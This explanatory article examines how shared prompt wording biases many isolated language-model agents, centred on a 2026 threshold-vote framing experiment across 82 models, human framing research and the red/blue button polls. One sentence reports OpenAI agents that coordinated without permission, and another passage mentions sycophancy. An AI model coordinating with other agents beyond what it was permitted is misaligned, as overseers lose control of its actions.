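# How Prompt Wording Biases Many Language-Model Agents That Run Without Communicating

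## Separate agents, shared prompts and framing effects

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of writing. They then train it further, partly on people's rankings of its answers, until it works as an assistant (Anthropic, *Glossary*). Companies often run such models side by side, each run answering its own request without seeing the others, and the runs commonly share one set of written instructions. A phrase that sways one run will then tend to sway the rest in the same direction, so mistakes that might have cancelled out over many separate decisions add up instead. The shift can be large. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a survival vote to 82 models in two wordings, and 4.3% of answers chose the riskier option under one wording, compared with 68.8% under the other.

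### Agents, prompts and temperature

An agent here is one run of a language model that receives a text and returns a decision. The word often means a system that carries out a long task with software tools, but the problem arises even when each agent answers a single question. Two agents may be runs of the same model, with identical weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), or of different models.

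An agent's prompt is the text it receives. In most services, the prompt has two parts. The first is the system prompt, in which the operator gives standing instructions, such as what role to play, which rules to apply and what to do in doubtful cases. The second is the user's request or the document to assess. Users usually don't see the system prompt, but the model processes both parts as one stretch of text, and either can affect the answer.

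The model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters on average for Claude. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is. Usually, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to add up to 1. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T approaches zero, the software draws the most likely token almost every time.

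A small calculation shows why this matters for large numbers of agents. Suppose that an agent must reply with a single letter and that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1 they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and roughly 98 agents in 100 answer A. Now let a change of wording tip the model slightly the other way, to 40% and 60%. At the higher temperature the share answering A falls by 20 percentage points. At the lower one it falls from 98% to 2%. A low temperature makes agents agree with one another, and it can turn a mild leaning into near-unanimity without making the answer any better. (The sum is this simple only when the first token is the whole answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first makes hundreds of draws along the way.)

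Operators cannot always adjust this setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature users send.

### One template, thousands of runs

Developers who serve thousands of customers usually reuse the same instructions through a prompt template, which Anthropic's guidance for developers describes as fixed text with marked slots for whatever varies between calls. In Anthropic's example of a translation service, the fixed text is an instruction to translate from English to Spanish, and the slot holds the text to be translated. For each request, the software fills the slot, sends the completed prompt to the model as a separate call, and returns the answer. Anthropic recommends a template whenever a developer expects any part of a prompt to recur, and the first benefit it lists is consistency.

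The calls can be independent of one another. Anthropic describes its interface as serving single queries or "stateless" conversations, so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the caller sends it again. Developers can also submit messages in batches, so ten thousand calls may go out under one template and share only the fixed text and the model.

Consumer chat services are the most familiar case. In the Claude web and mobile apps, Anthropic places a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The prompt supplies current information such as the date and encourages habits such as using a standard format for code snippets. Anthropic revises it periodically, and each edit applies to every conversation that begins after it.

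Anthropic publishes guides for businesses on several uses that fit this pattern. A customer support agent answers one customer at a time, a ticket router decides which department should handle a complaint, and a content moderator decides whether a post may stay up. The guides show what Anthropic expects its customers to build, but they aren't evidence of how many have built it. Wang and Zhang also name customer service and recommendation systems as places where agents process requests in isolation, but they don't describe a particular deployment. Decision support could work the same way. For example, an employer could put its hiring criteria in the fixed part of a template and one application in the slot, so that a different agent assessed each applicant using the same description of what to look for.

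Even a small change in wording could bias a group of content-moderation agents. "Remove the post if it breaks the rules" and "keep the post unless it breaks the rules" call for the same action on every post. But if the first wording makes a model slightly more likely to remove posts, every agent using that template will have the same bias.

### The disease problem

Psychologists studied this sensitivity in people long before language models existed. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia a questionnaire about a hypothetical disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people in the United States. The students had to choose between two programs to combat the disease. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and a second group read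 about lives lost.

| Wording | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds that none are: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that 600 die: 78% |

The two sure programs are identical, since saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and the two risky programs are identical in the same way. Yet a large majority chose the sure program in the first group, and a large majority chose the risky one in the second. This is a framing effect: a change in decision caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to a change of viewpoint that makes the lower of two mountains look taller, and held that a rational preference should stay the same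 despite the change. Each student read only one version, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two groups. An operator who has written only one template has no second group to compare.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the later, more exact form, in which the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. On that scale, saving 200 lives is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so people prefer the sure program. For losses, 400 deaths count as about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as about 186, so people prefer the gamble. These figures leave out the theory's separate adjustment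 for how people weigh probabilities. The theory also gives losses roughly double the weight of gains, but this doesn't affect the choice between the two losses because it multiplies both equally.

The original gap between the two groups, 50 percentage points in the share choosing the sure program, is larger than most found since. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems in which 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. A more recent study that varied the subject matter, the numbers and the layout found a gap of about 26 points. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers dozens of countries, 66.2% chose the sure gain and 36.5% the sure loss. The effect in people is reliable but about half as large as in the original result, and many respondents choose the same way whichever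 version they read.

### Which changes of wording count as framing

The disease problem describes the same facts as either gains or losses. Kühberger, following the political scientist James Druckman, calls this equivalency framing and distinguishes it from emphasis framing, where each description emphasizes some considerations and leaves out others. Druckman's example is government help for the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Someone who favors it more under the first description than under the second isn't being inconsistent, because the two descriptions supply different reasons. In one count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, about 60% studied emphasis framing and 20% studied equivalency framing.

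Changes in tone are hard to separate from changes in the information stated. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to infer the 400 deaths, so even a pure gain-loss wording changes which outcomes are stated. Druckman ran the disease problem with both outcomes stated, 200 saved and 400 dead, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that this result does not show whether the second tone or the second number removed the effect. This matters for judging an agent's answer, because two different faults can produce the same shift in the percentages. A model may be reacting to the tone of "saved" or "die", or it may have misunderstood the problem by failing to infer the unstated outcome.

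Research on language models runs into the same difficulty. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) define framing as a difference in how prompts with the same meaning are expressed. Their plainest example, "A is better than B" against "B is worse than A", fits this definition exactly. But they also treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as one stereotype in two framings. Neither sentence strictly implies the other, since a person could be more emotional than someone else and just as rational. On one benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, they found that the models' bias was on average twice as large under negative wordings as under positive ones.

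In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) rewrote 1,000 real texts in a more positive or more negative light. All eleven models they tested responded to the rewriting much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. The people judged sentiment, so the comparison is evidence about how a text comes across, and only indirectly about what an agent would decide.

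Sycophancy and changed instructions can both look like framing effects. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. If the person posing the disease problem adds that they strongly favour the sure program, a shift towards it may be sycophancy, because the prompt now contains the user's opinion and neither of the 1981 versions did. An instruction such as "Choose whichever program makes 600 deaths least likely" sets a standard for the choice, so an agent that moves to the sure program is following the instruction. To attribute a shift to gain-loss framing, an experimenter has to change only the wording and keep the facts, the user's apparent wishes and the standard of choice the same. Real edits to prompts seldom meet this condition. An operator who replaces "help customers gain" with "protect customers from loss" may intend only a change of style, but the model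 may treat it as a new policy, and an observer can't tell from the answers alone whether it did.

### Why isolation does not give independence

Wang and Zhang use the term "independent agents" for runs of a model that cannot communicate, share no memory and have no information about what other runs are doing. Isolation is a better word for this condition. Operators do not always achieve the isolation they intend. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission. But even perfect isolation is a weaker condition than statistical independence, where knowing one agent's answer would not help you predict another's.

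The disease problem shows the difference. Suppose a class has answered one of the two versions in silence, and a visitor thinks each version is equally likely to have been used. Going by the 1981 percentages, 28% of the class chose the risky program if they read about lives saved and 78% if they read about lives lost, so the visitor's best estimate for any given student is 53%. The visitor then looks at one answer sheet and finds the risky program. The lives-lost version is now more likely, and the estimate for the next student rises to about 65%. The students never spoke to each other, but they all read the same version, so one student's answer is evidence about what the others chose.

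Someone who knew the prompt's wording and exactly how strongly it sways the agents would learn nothing about one agent's answer from another's. In that narrow sense, the answers of isolated agents are independent. But an operator running many agents rarely knows how much the prompt template biases their answers, and may take the same verdict from 95 agents in 100 as strong confirmation.

Agents can also resemble one another far more than students do. Some students in a class are cautious and others take risks, but copies of one model have the same weights and differ only in which tokens are randomly drawn. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, shows a model suggesting an unconventional name for a cat three times at each of several temperatures. At both 0.2 and 0.7, all three suggestions are versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". A formula gives the number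 of separate opinions a group of such agents is worth, based on how closely their answers are correlated.

In most services, the agents answer different questions. Each moderator sees a different post, and many posts are so clear-cut that no reasonable wording would change the outcome. The answers therefore vary a good deal, and the operator may see nothing odd. The shared bias affects the borderline cases, where a template that pushes one agent towards removal is likely to push the others the same way.

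## The threshold vote put to 82 models

Wang and Zhang asked each model to take part in an imaginary vote between two options. Anyone who chooses Option A survives whatever the others do, while anyone who chooses Option B survives only if at least half of the voters choose it. The jump from 4.3% to 68.8% came from describing these rules in two different ways.

In the personal-survival wording, every living human must now choose between two options. "If you choose option A, you will survive." If you choose B and less than 50% of people do the same, you will die. The reader has to infer what happens to those who choose B if at least half do. In the group-survival wording, if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die. "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive." This version never states that choosing A is safe. Both prompts add that everyone's votes will be announced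 afterward, ask which option the model would choose if it were a living person, and request a single letter in reply.

Some differences between the two prompts have little to do with whose survival comes first. Only the personal-survival wording mentions every living human, and only the group-survival wording contains the word "please". The two also treat an exact tie differently, so they may not pose the same problem. The experiment therefore compares two complete prompts and can't show which phrase affected the models' votes.

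Option A is the safe choice in both versions. A model biased toward the letter A would choose it both times, so letter bias alone can't produce a gap between the versions, although it could hide one.

### Running the trials

Wang and Zhang kept the runs apart by turning off any memory of earlier calls, limiting each trial to one request and one reply, opening a new session for each trial, and checking that the system prompt was empty. They also ran the two wordings separately, so neither was in a model's context when it answered the other. These steps isolated the runs but did not make them statistically independent.

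The revised version of the paper covers 82 models from 11 families, which are lines of related models such as GPT or Claude. Each model answered each wording 20 times, giving 1,640 answers per wording and 3,280 in all. The temperature was 0.1, and responses were limited to 1,000 tokens. All calls went through one relay, an intermediary between the researchers and the models. If the relay had added text or supplied the wrong model, the check for an empty system prompt might not have caught it. Such a fault would probably affect both wordings alike, so it is unlikely to explain the overall gap, but it could distort a comparison between families.

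Wang and Zhang classify each reply as a clear choice of A, a clear choice of B, or non-compliant (C). Non-compliant replies include refusals, explanations that never reach a choice, ambiguous replies and irrelevant output. Wang and Zhang include these replies in the total when they calculate the share choosing B, so a refusal lowers that share as much as a vote for A does. In the first version of the paper, GPT models gave 100 answers to the group-survival wording, of which 67 were B and eight were non-compliant. The reported share is 67%, but it would be 73% without the non-compliant replies.

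Wang and Zhang also hypothesized that isolation increases framing effects, but they ran no trials in which agents could communicate.

### The overall result

Option B received 70 of 1,640 answers under the personal-survival wording and 1,128 of 1,640 under the group-survival wording. The framing gap, written ΔP, is the second share minus the first, or 0.645 (64.5 percentage points). Nobody counted the answers as a real vote, but if they had been counted that way, B would have fallen far short of half under the personal-survival wording and its 70 supporters would have died. B would have won under the group-survival wording, and everyone would have lived.

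Each model gave the same number of answers, so 0.645 is also the average of the 82 models' separate gaps. That average could arise if every model shifted by about two-thirds, or if 53 models switched completely and the other 29 did not change. The low temperature makes something closer to the second pattern more likely. The average is therefore a poor guide for an operator running thousands of copies of a single model, because nearly all the copies may switch together or hardly any may.

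The gap varied widely between model families. Mistral's was 1.00, meaning that, allowing for rounding, none of its models' answers were B under the personal-survival wording and all were B under the other. Grok's gap was 0.65, about the average for all models, and DeepSeek's was 0.10.

Wang and Zhang interpret the overall pattern as a sign of "instrumental rationality", meaning putting one's own interests ahead of the group's. They correctly predicted that B's share would be low under the personal-survival wording and higher under the group-survival wording. But the label is hard to apply because most answers to the group-survival wording, from the same models in the same isolation, accepted a personal risk for a better group outcome. The tendency largely disappears when the prompt changes, so it reflects the prompts as much as the models. Wang and Zhang call their interpretation speculative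 and note that language models have no survival drive of their own.

### Family gaps in the first version

The first version of the paper used the same design with five runs per wording instead of 20, a temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and a limit of 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000. It covered eight model families.

| Family | Answers per wording | Chose B, personal-survival | Chose B, group-survival | Gap (ΔP) |
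|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40 | 3 | 39 | 0.90 |
| Llama | 45 | 5 | 45 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 90 | 5 | 70 | 0.72 |
| Gemini | 55 | 0 | 37 | 0.67 |
| GPT | 99 and 100 | 2 | 67 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 3 | 18 | 0.50 |
| GLM | 45 | 7 | 28 | 0.47 |
| Grok | 40 | 14 | 21 | 0.18 |

In total, the models chose B 39 times out of 444 (8.8%) under the personal-survival wording and 325 times out of 445 (73.0%) under the group-survival wording. The gap is 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.5 in the revised version. The average gap across a large, mixed set of models therefore held up when the researchers changed the temperature, the number of runs and which models they included.

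The family figures changed much more between versions. In the first version, Grok had the smallest gap, at 0.18, and Wang and Zhang cited it as a family with little sensitivity to framing. In the revision, Grok's gap is 0.65, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and is now the smallest. An operator who chose Grok for its steadiness after reading the first version would have chosen an average family by the revised figures.

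Several things changed at once between the versions, including the set of models, so the cause can't be identified. Dividing the first version's answers by five runs per model gives 89 models. The revision has 82, spread over more families, so at least seven of the original models were dropped. The first version is also unclear about which models it tested. Its appendix lists 93, and the number for each family matches the table of answers only for Llama. For DeepSeek, the appendix lists 14 models, but the table's 30 answers would come from six models at five runs each.

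With so few models in a family, each one can change the family's result substantially. If DeepSeek's figure came from six models, a single model switching completely would move the family's gap by 0.17, and dropping or replacing two or three could account for the whole fall from 0.50 to 0.10. Grok's 40 answers imply eight models, so one switching completely would move that family's gap by 0.125.

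Wang and Zhang concluded from the first version that the effects are "consistent within families but divergent across families", and they recommended profiling each family before deployment. Both versions show wide differences between families, which gives some support to the claim of divergence. But family totals can't establish consistency within a family, because they hide any disagreement among its models. A profile is also useful only if it is still accurate when the operator needs it. The two versions suggest that operators should test the exact model and settings they will use, and repeat the test when either changes.

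### What 20 runs of one model are worth

Wang and Zhang used the chi-square test to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if wording made no difference. In the first version, Claude's models chose B in 42 of 80 answers, so the expected count was about 21 under each prompt. The actual counts were 3 and 39. The test squares each difference from 21, divides by 21 and adds the results, which gives 30.9. Doing the same for A and for non-compliant responses brings the total to 64.97. A total above 5.99 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the customary standard for ruling out chance.

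That standard assumes that each answer is independent evidence. Counting every answer five times would make the chi-square value five times larger without adding any information. Repeated runs of one model at a low temperature come close to doing this. If a model answers B 98% of the time, the experimenter learns very little from its second answer about how models in general respond to the prompt, and almost nothing from its twentieth.

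In the first version's counts, every figure for Llama and Qwen is a multiple of five, which suggests that each of those models gave the same answer all five times. Other families were less consistent. For example, DeepSeek's models chose B three times under the personal-survival wording, so at least one of them must have changed its answer between runs.

The correction can change a verdict. If each model's five runs counted as only one observation, Claude's chi-square value would fall from 64.97 to about 13, still well above 5.99. DeepSeek's would fall from 18.45 to 3.7, and its gap of 0.50 would no longer meet the standard. The right value lies somewhere between these extremes, depending on how often runs of the same model disagree. (Three of the printed values also contain slips. Recalculating from the counts gives 72.0 for Llama, 96.6 for Qwen and 20.6 for GLM, where the paper has 80.0,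 120.0 and 15.75. None of these changes the paper's verdict on whether the family's gap is significant.)

The revised version raised the number of runs to 20 and lowered the temperature, but its chi-square tests still treat every run as independent. More runs measure each model's behavior at those settings more precisely. They add little evidence about a model family, yet they can multiply the chi-square statistic by up to 20. A better analysis would calculate one gap for each model and use those 82 numbers.

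Chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall gap, even though the models' answers aren't fully independent. A chi-square test on the revised totals gives about 1,472. Dividing by 20, as if every model had repeated itself perfectly, leaves about 74, still far above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. A cruder check is to count each family once. All 11 gaps point in the same direction, which would happen about once in a thousand times if wording had no effect and each family were independent and equally likely to lean either way. The families aren't fully independent, however, since their developers train on much of the same text.

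The family comparisons are weaker. DeepSeek's gap was 0.50 at first and later fell to 0.10. If all 30 answers per wording count separately, the standard error of the first gap (a measure of how far a figure is likely to stray by chance) is about 0.10, and the fall would be hard to explain by chance. If the six models count once each, the standard error is about 0.23, and a different handful of models could produce a fall that large.

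The experiment tested 82 models but used only one prompt of each kind, and more runs or models can't make up for that. Another pair of prompts making the same contrast between personal and group survival might produce a gap of 30 or 90 points, and Wang and Zhang acknowledge that their results depend on the wordings they chose. The 64.5-point gap measures the effect of swapping these two prompts, not how sensitive models are to framing in general.

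### Answers with visible reasoning

In an exploratory analysis, Wang and Zhang split the revised data by whether the response included visible reasoning, which is text where the model worked through the problem before answering. The gap was 0.757 in the 1,278 trials without visible reasoning and 0.251 in the 362 trials with it. The difference could mean that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording, but it has several other possible explanations.

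The researchers did not assign reasoning at random, so models that show their reasoning may also differ from the others in developer, size and training. A family made up mostly of models that show their reasoning would have a small gap in both breakdowns, and the split can't be used to determine which feature is responsible. At least one model must also have landed in both groups, because every model ran 20 times per wording and neither group's number of runs (1,278 and 362) is a multiple of 20. Some services hide a model's reasoning, so a reasoning model could end up in the group without it.

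The totals also show that the gap shrank because fewer answers chose B under the group-survival wording. Only 70 answers chose B under the personal-survival wording. Even if all 70 had included visible reasoning, they would make up 19% of the 362 reasoning trials. Adding the gap of 0.251 means that at most about 44% of the reasoning trials chose B under the group-survival wording, compared with 68.8% of all trials. It is still unclear what the reasoning trials produced instead of B.

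Wang and Zhang don't report how many of the remaining responses were votes for A and how many were non-compliant. If most were votes for A, the reasoning models were choosing the safe option whatever the wording. But the 1,000-token limit may have cut some of them off before they answered, since such limits often include the reasoning. Those responses would contain no clear choice and would count as non-compliant.

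In a hypothetical example, a model would choose B 5% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, a gap of 75 points. If the limit cut off two-thirds of its runs under both wordings, the recorded shares would be about 2% and 27%, a gap of 25 points, even though the model was just as sensitive to wording. Cutoffs would have to be very common to produce the whole difference this way, but fewer could produce part of it. Studies that vary how much room the same model has to reason are a much better test.

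### The button question

A very similar problem spread widely online in late April 2026. *Which Button Would You Press* (Pirate Wires, 2026) credits it to Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) traces it further back, to a poll by another user's 12-year-old son. In the problem, everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Blue corresponds to Option B, and the description is close to the group-survival wording, except that it names the risky option first and makes the vote private.

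YouGov's poll *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) put the question to 1,112 adult US citizens in the first week of May. Half saw the original colors, and 64% of them chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% weren't sure. The other half saw yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red, and 62% of them chose yellow, 24% chose purple and 14% weren't sure. People's choices under this kind of wording are similar to the models' 68.8%, although the models had no "not sure" option. Among respondents who chose a color, 77% picked blue in the first group and 72% picked yellow in the second.

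The poll can't show whether people have a framing gap of the same size, because no respondent read a version that led with personal safety. It tested only the colors, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. YouGov gives a margin of 3.9 points for the whole sample, which works out to about 5.5 for each half.

Among smaller groups the differences were larger and went in opposite directions. Republicans were less likely to choose blue (49%) than yellow (63%), which might reflect the parties' colors. Independents moved just as far the other way, from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow, which party colors don't obviously explain. With only 155 to 206 people in each of these groups, both shifts may be noise. If they were real, they would show that people's differing reactions to the same cue, which identical agents lack, can leave the total almost unchanged.

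People also began asking language models the question. Agarwal, writing for the AI company Softmax, reports that small changes in wording and context alter the answers. Models that answered quickly often leaned towards blue, while those that reasoned more explicitly more often chose red, usually because red is never worse for the person pressing it. This fits the lower share for B in Wang and Zhang's reasoning trials. Agarwal's observation is informal and gives no counts, and he warns that the results have no conclusive interpretation.

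The software vendor Opper put the original button question to 50 models in its *AI Roundtable Poll* and published the individual votes. It recorded 39 votes, 20 for blue and 19 for red. All seven Claude models chose blue, which agrees with the 39 out of 40 in Wang and Zhang's first version. The ten OpenAI models split evenly, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 among those choosing blue and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 among those choosing red, so a family average of 50% would hide how each model voted. Each model voted only once, so the totals could easily change if the poll were repeated. Two smaller polls used the same text with four models each. One ended three to one for red and the other tied.

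Opper's pages also allow a rough test of wording on the same models. The question in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* opened with "If you press the red button, you live" and then described blue as fatal unless half the world pressed it, much like the personal-survival wording. All five models chose red. Another Opper poll kept the group-style description but swapped the colors, making red the risky button. Four models answered all three versions.

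| Model | Group-style, blue risky | Group-style, red risky | Personal-style, blue risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| GPT-5.5 | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Grok 4.20 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Claude Opus 4.7 shows the clearest effect of wording. It chose the risky button, whatever its color, in all four polls with a group-style description, and the safe one when the question opened with personal safety. GPT-5.5 also moved to the safe button under the personal-style wording, but it had already done so when only the colors and a detail of the threshold changed, so framing may not explain its switch. The other two models always chose the safe button. No model moved towards the risky button under the personal-style wording, which matches the direction of the 2026 experiment. But these are single votes, and the personal-style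 page labels its session a debate. If the models could read one another's answers there, they did not reach their unanimous choice in isolation.

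## Whether the two wordings are equivalent, and whether either answer is a mistake

Calling the difference between the answers to the two prompts a bias implies that a sensible voter would answer both the same way. That follows only if the prompts pose the same problem and the problem has one right answer, and there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### What each wording leaves out

Wang and Zhang support their claim of equivalence with a table of four cases. The chooser picks A or B, and B's share of the vote either reaches half or falls short. The chooser dies in only one case, by picking B when B falls short. The table gives the same outcomes for both wordings, but some entries depend on inference because neither prompt covers every case explicitly.

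| Chooser's vote | B's share | Outcome | Personal-survival wording | Group-survival wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than half | Lives | Explicit | Explicit |
| A | Less than half | Lives | Explicit | Implicit |
| B | More than half | Lives | Implicit | Explicit |
| B | Less than half | Dies | Explicit | Explicit |

The personal-survival wording omits the fact that everyone lives if B wins, and the group-survival wording omits the fact that A is always safe. Each wording leaves out the best argument for the option that most of the models' answers did not choose.

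Most readers would fill these gaps without noticing. Someone who reads "you will die if fewer than half choose B" normally assumes that they will live otherwise. But the personal-survival wording describes only what happens to "you", so the reader also has to realize that the same rule applies to everyone else, and that a vote for B could therefore help save other people who chose B.

Such omissions can matter a great deal. In the disease problem, stating the missing 400 deaths removed the framing effect, and Kühberger adds that deleting an outcome from the risky program's description also changes the effect radically. Wang and Zhang did not test a prompt that stated all four cases, so their data can't separate the effect of the missing facts from the effect of the emphasis.

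But the missing fact in the group-survival wording shouldn't change a selfish voter's decision. Even if the voter has no idea what happens to A-choosers when A wins, choosing A can't turn out worse than choosing B, because B-choosers certainly die in that case.

The prompts also differ at exactly 50%. Wang and Zhang's table counts a tie as a win for B, which fits the personal-survival wording, since 50% is not less than 50%. The group-survival wording covers only majorities for A or B, so the result of a tie is undefined. This hardly matters among eight billion voters, but when there are only two voters and they disagree, the tie rule determines whether one of them dies.

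Abstentions cause a similar problem. If 45% choose A, 40% choose B and 15% refuse to vote, B-choosers die under the personal-survival wording, while neither condition of the group-survival wording applies. Only the personal-survival wording rules out abstentions, by requiring every living human to choose. The two prompts are therefore not logically equivalent. But ties and abstentions seem unlikely to have changed many of the models' votes, and correcting two sentences would remove both differences.

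### What a speaker's choice of words can reveal

Two logically equivalent descriptions may still deserve different responses. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. This condition often fails because people rarely choose their words at random.

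McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, restate the argument and review the experiments behind it. In one, experimenters gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups then held the same amount, but participants were more likely to pick the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. They used the wording as information about how full the cup had been before.

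A speaker's choice of words can also reveal their opinion. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either remarkably good or remarkably bad and then described its record to a manager. Those who read about the good team were more likely to report the number of successes than the number of failures. So when a manager hears that 30 of 50 projects succeeded, rather than that 20 failed, the wording is some evidence that the team is good.

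The same could be true of the threshold vote. A person who writes that everyone will survive if B wins probably hopes that readers will choose B, while one who opens with the guaranteed safety of A probably thinks B is a foolish risk. In *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, Soave (2026) argues for red, the equivalent of Option A, and complains that the original button question's phrasing is "highly suggestive". His own version begins with survival for anyone who presses red and describes blue as fatal unless 51% press it, which is very close to the personal-survival wording. The leakage argument depends on this link between opinion and wording, though a single writer proves little.

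One reply is that Wang and Zhang weren't recommending a vote in the 2026 experiment, since they sent both prompts to every model. McKenzie and colleagues agree that when experimenters assign descriptions at random, the choice of description carries no information. A model that took the group-survival wording as advice was therefore wrong in this case.

But the model had no way to discover that. It received one prompt in an empty session, and treating wording as a hint may serve it well in ordinary use, when people choose their words for a reason. McKenzie and colleagues use the psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which break a rule of rationality on artificial test material, and mistakes, which are wrong judgments with real consequences. For example, optical illusions fool people because the eye relies on cues that usually work in a three-dimensional world, so someone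 who makes the error on paper may still judge distances well outside.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that the leakage argument is not well established for risky choices. The disease problem describes both programs in terms of lives saved or both in terms of lives lost, so it is unclear why a speaker's preference for talking about lives saved should count in favor of the sure program. Leakage explains the threshold vote more easily, because each wording reassures the reader about a different option. But a full explanation would still have to show that writers who favor B tend to use the group-survival wording, and that their favoring B gives the reader a good reason to choose it. Wang and Zhang did not test either claim.

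### The case for each option

For a voter who cares only about surviving, option A is never worse than B and sometimes better. In game theory, this means that A weakly dominates B.

Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. If everyone chooses A, a voter who switches to B dies. If everyone chooses B, a voter who switches to A lives, but would have lived anyway. Any other result in which B reaches half is also an equilibrium, because everyone already survives. Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026) presents only A, the safe option, as the Nash equilibrium, and connects B, the risky one, with the outcome that does the least damage. But everyone also survives if all choose A, and people die only when some choose B but fewer than half do.

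The two equilibria still differ in the incentive to switch. A voter in the all-B group loses nothing by switching to A, and the slightest doubt about the others gives a selfish voter a reason to do so. Voters in the all-A group have no comparable reason to switch to B.

This structure makes Wang and Zhang's labels contestable. They associate the personal-survival wording with "instrumental" rationality and the group-survival wording with "cooperative" rationality, which puts collective welfare first. They also compare the vote to a threshold public goods game, in which a group receives some benefit only if enough members contribute. In an ordinary game like that, everyone misses the benefit when nobody contributes, but in this vote nobody needs saving when nobody chooses B, because the only people a B majority rescues are those who chose B.

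Soave argues for A on the grounds that everybody lives if everyone presses red, and each person who presses it secures their own safety without harming anyone else who presses it. He thinks the blue-pressers impose on others, because they put themselves in danger and then need half the world to join them. He compares them to travelers who pass up a safe path through the jungle for one with quicksand and count on others to rescue them. He adds that with eight billion voters, the chance that any one vote decides the result is too small to matter.

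People who choose B usually do so because they expect others to choose it too. Open Forum lists some of their reasons: they fear that family and friends might pick blue, they would feel responsible for deaths if they picked red, they believe that people are basically good, or they worry about what others would think of them. The worry about reputation has more force in Wang and Zhang's prompts than in the original puzzle, because in both prompts everyone's votes are announced. The worry about family is a direct answer to Soave. Everyone would be safe if everyone pressed red, but a voter who is sure that some people will press blue has to choose between trying to get half to press blue and letting those people die.

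### An example with 101 voters

The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about what other people will do. To separate these, suppose 101 people vote, so a tie is impossible, and one of them counts every life equally, including her own. Her vote changes the outcome in two situations.

If exactly 50 of the other 100 choose B, her vote for B brings the total to 51 and everyone lives. If she votes for A instead, 50 people die. If fewer than 50 of the others choose B, B loses whatever she does, and a vote for B only adds her own death. If more than 50 choose it, everyone lives either way. She should therefore choose B when

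50 × P(exactly 50 of the other 100 choose B) > P(fewer than 50 of them do).

Now suppose each of the others chooses B with the same probability, independently of the rest. The answer depends on that probability.

| Chance that each other voter chooses B | Expected lives saved by voting B | Expected lives lost by voting B | Better vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Almost 0 | 1.00 | A |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.97 | A |
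| 50% | 3.98 | 0.46 | B |
| 68.8% | 0.002 | 0.00003 | B |

B becomes the better vote once its share reaches just under 42%. Under the group-survival wording its share is 68.8%, so B is technically the better vote, but it is so certain to win that one more vote hardly matters.

The right choice also depends on the voter's values. At 50%, a voter who gave her own life nine times the weight of a stranger's would expect voting B to lose slightly more than it saved, so she should choose A. The example shows only that someone who weights all lives equally can't pick the right option without a belief about what the others will do.

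The result also depends heavily on the assumption that she knows the probability. If she has no idea, she might treat every number of B votes from 0 to 100 as equally likely, with a probability of 1/101 each. The expected saving is then 50 × 1/101, or 50/101. The expected loss is also 50/101, because 50 of the possible numbers are below 50, so the two options tie exactly.

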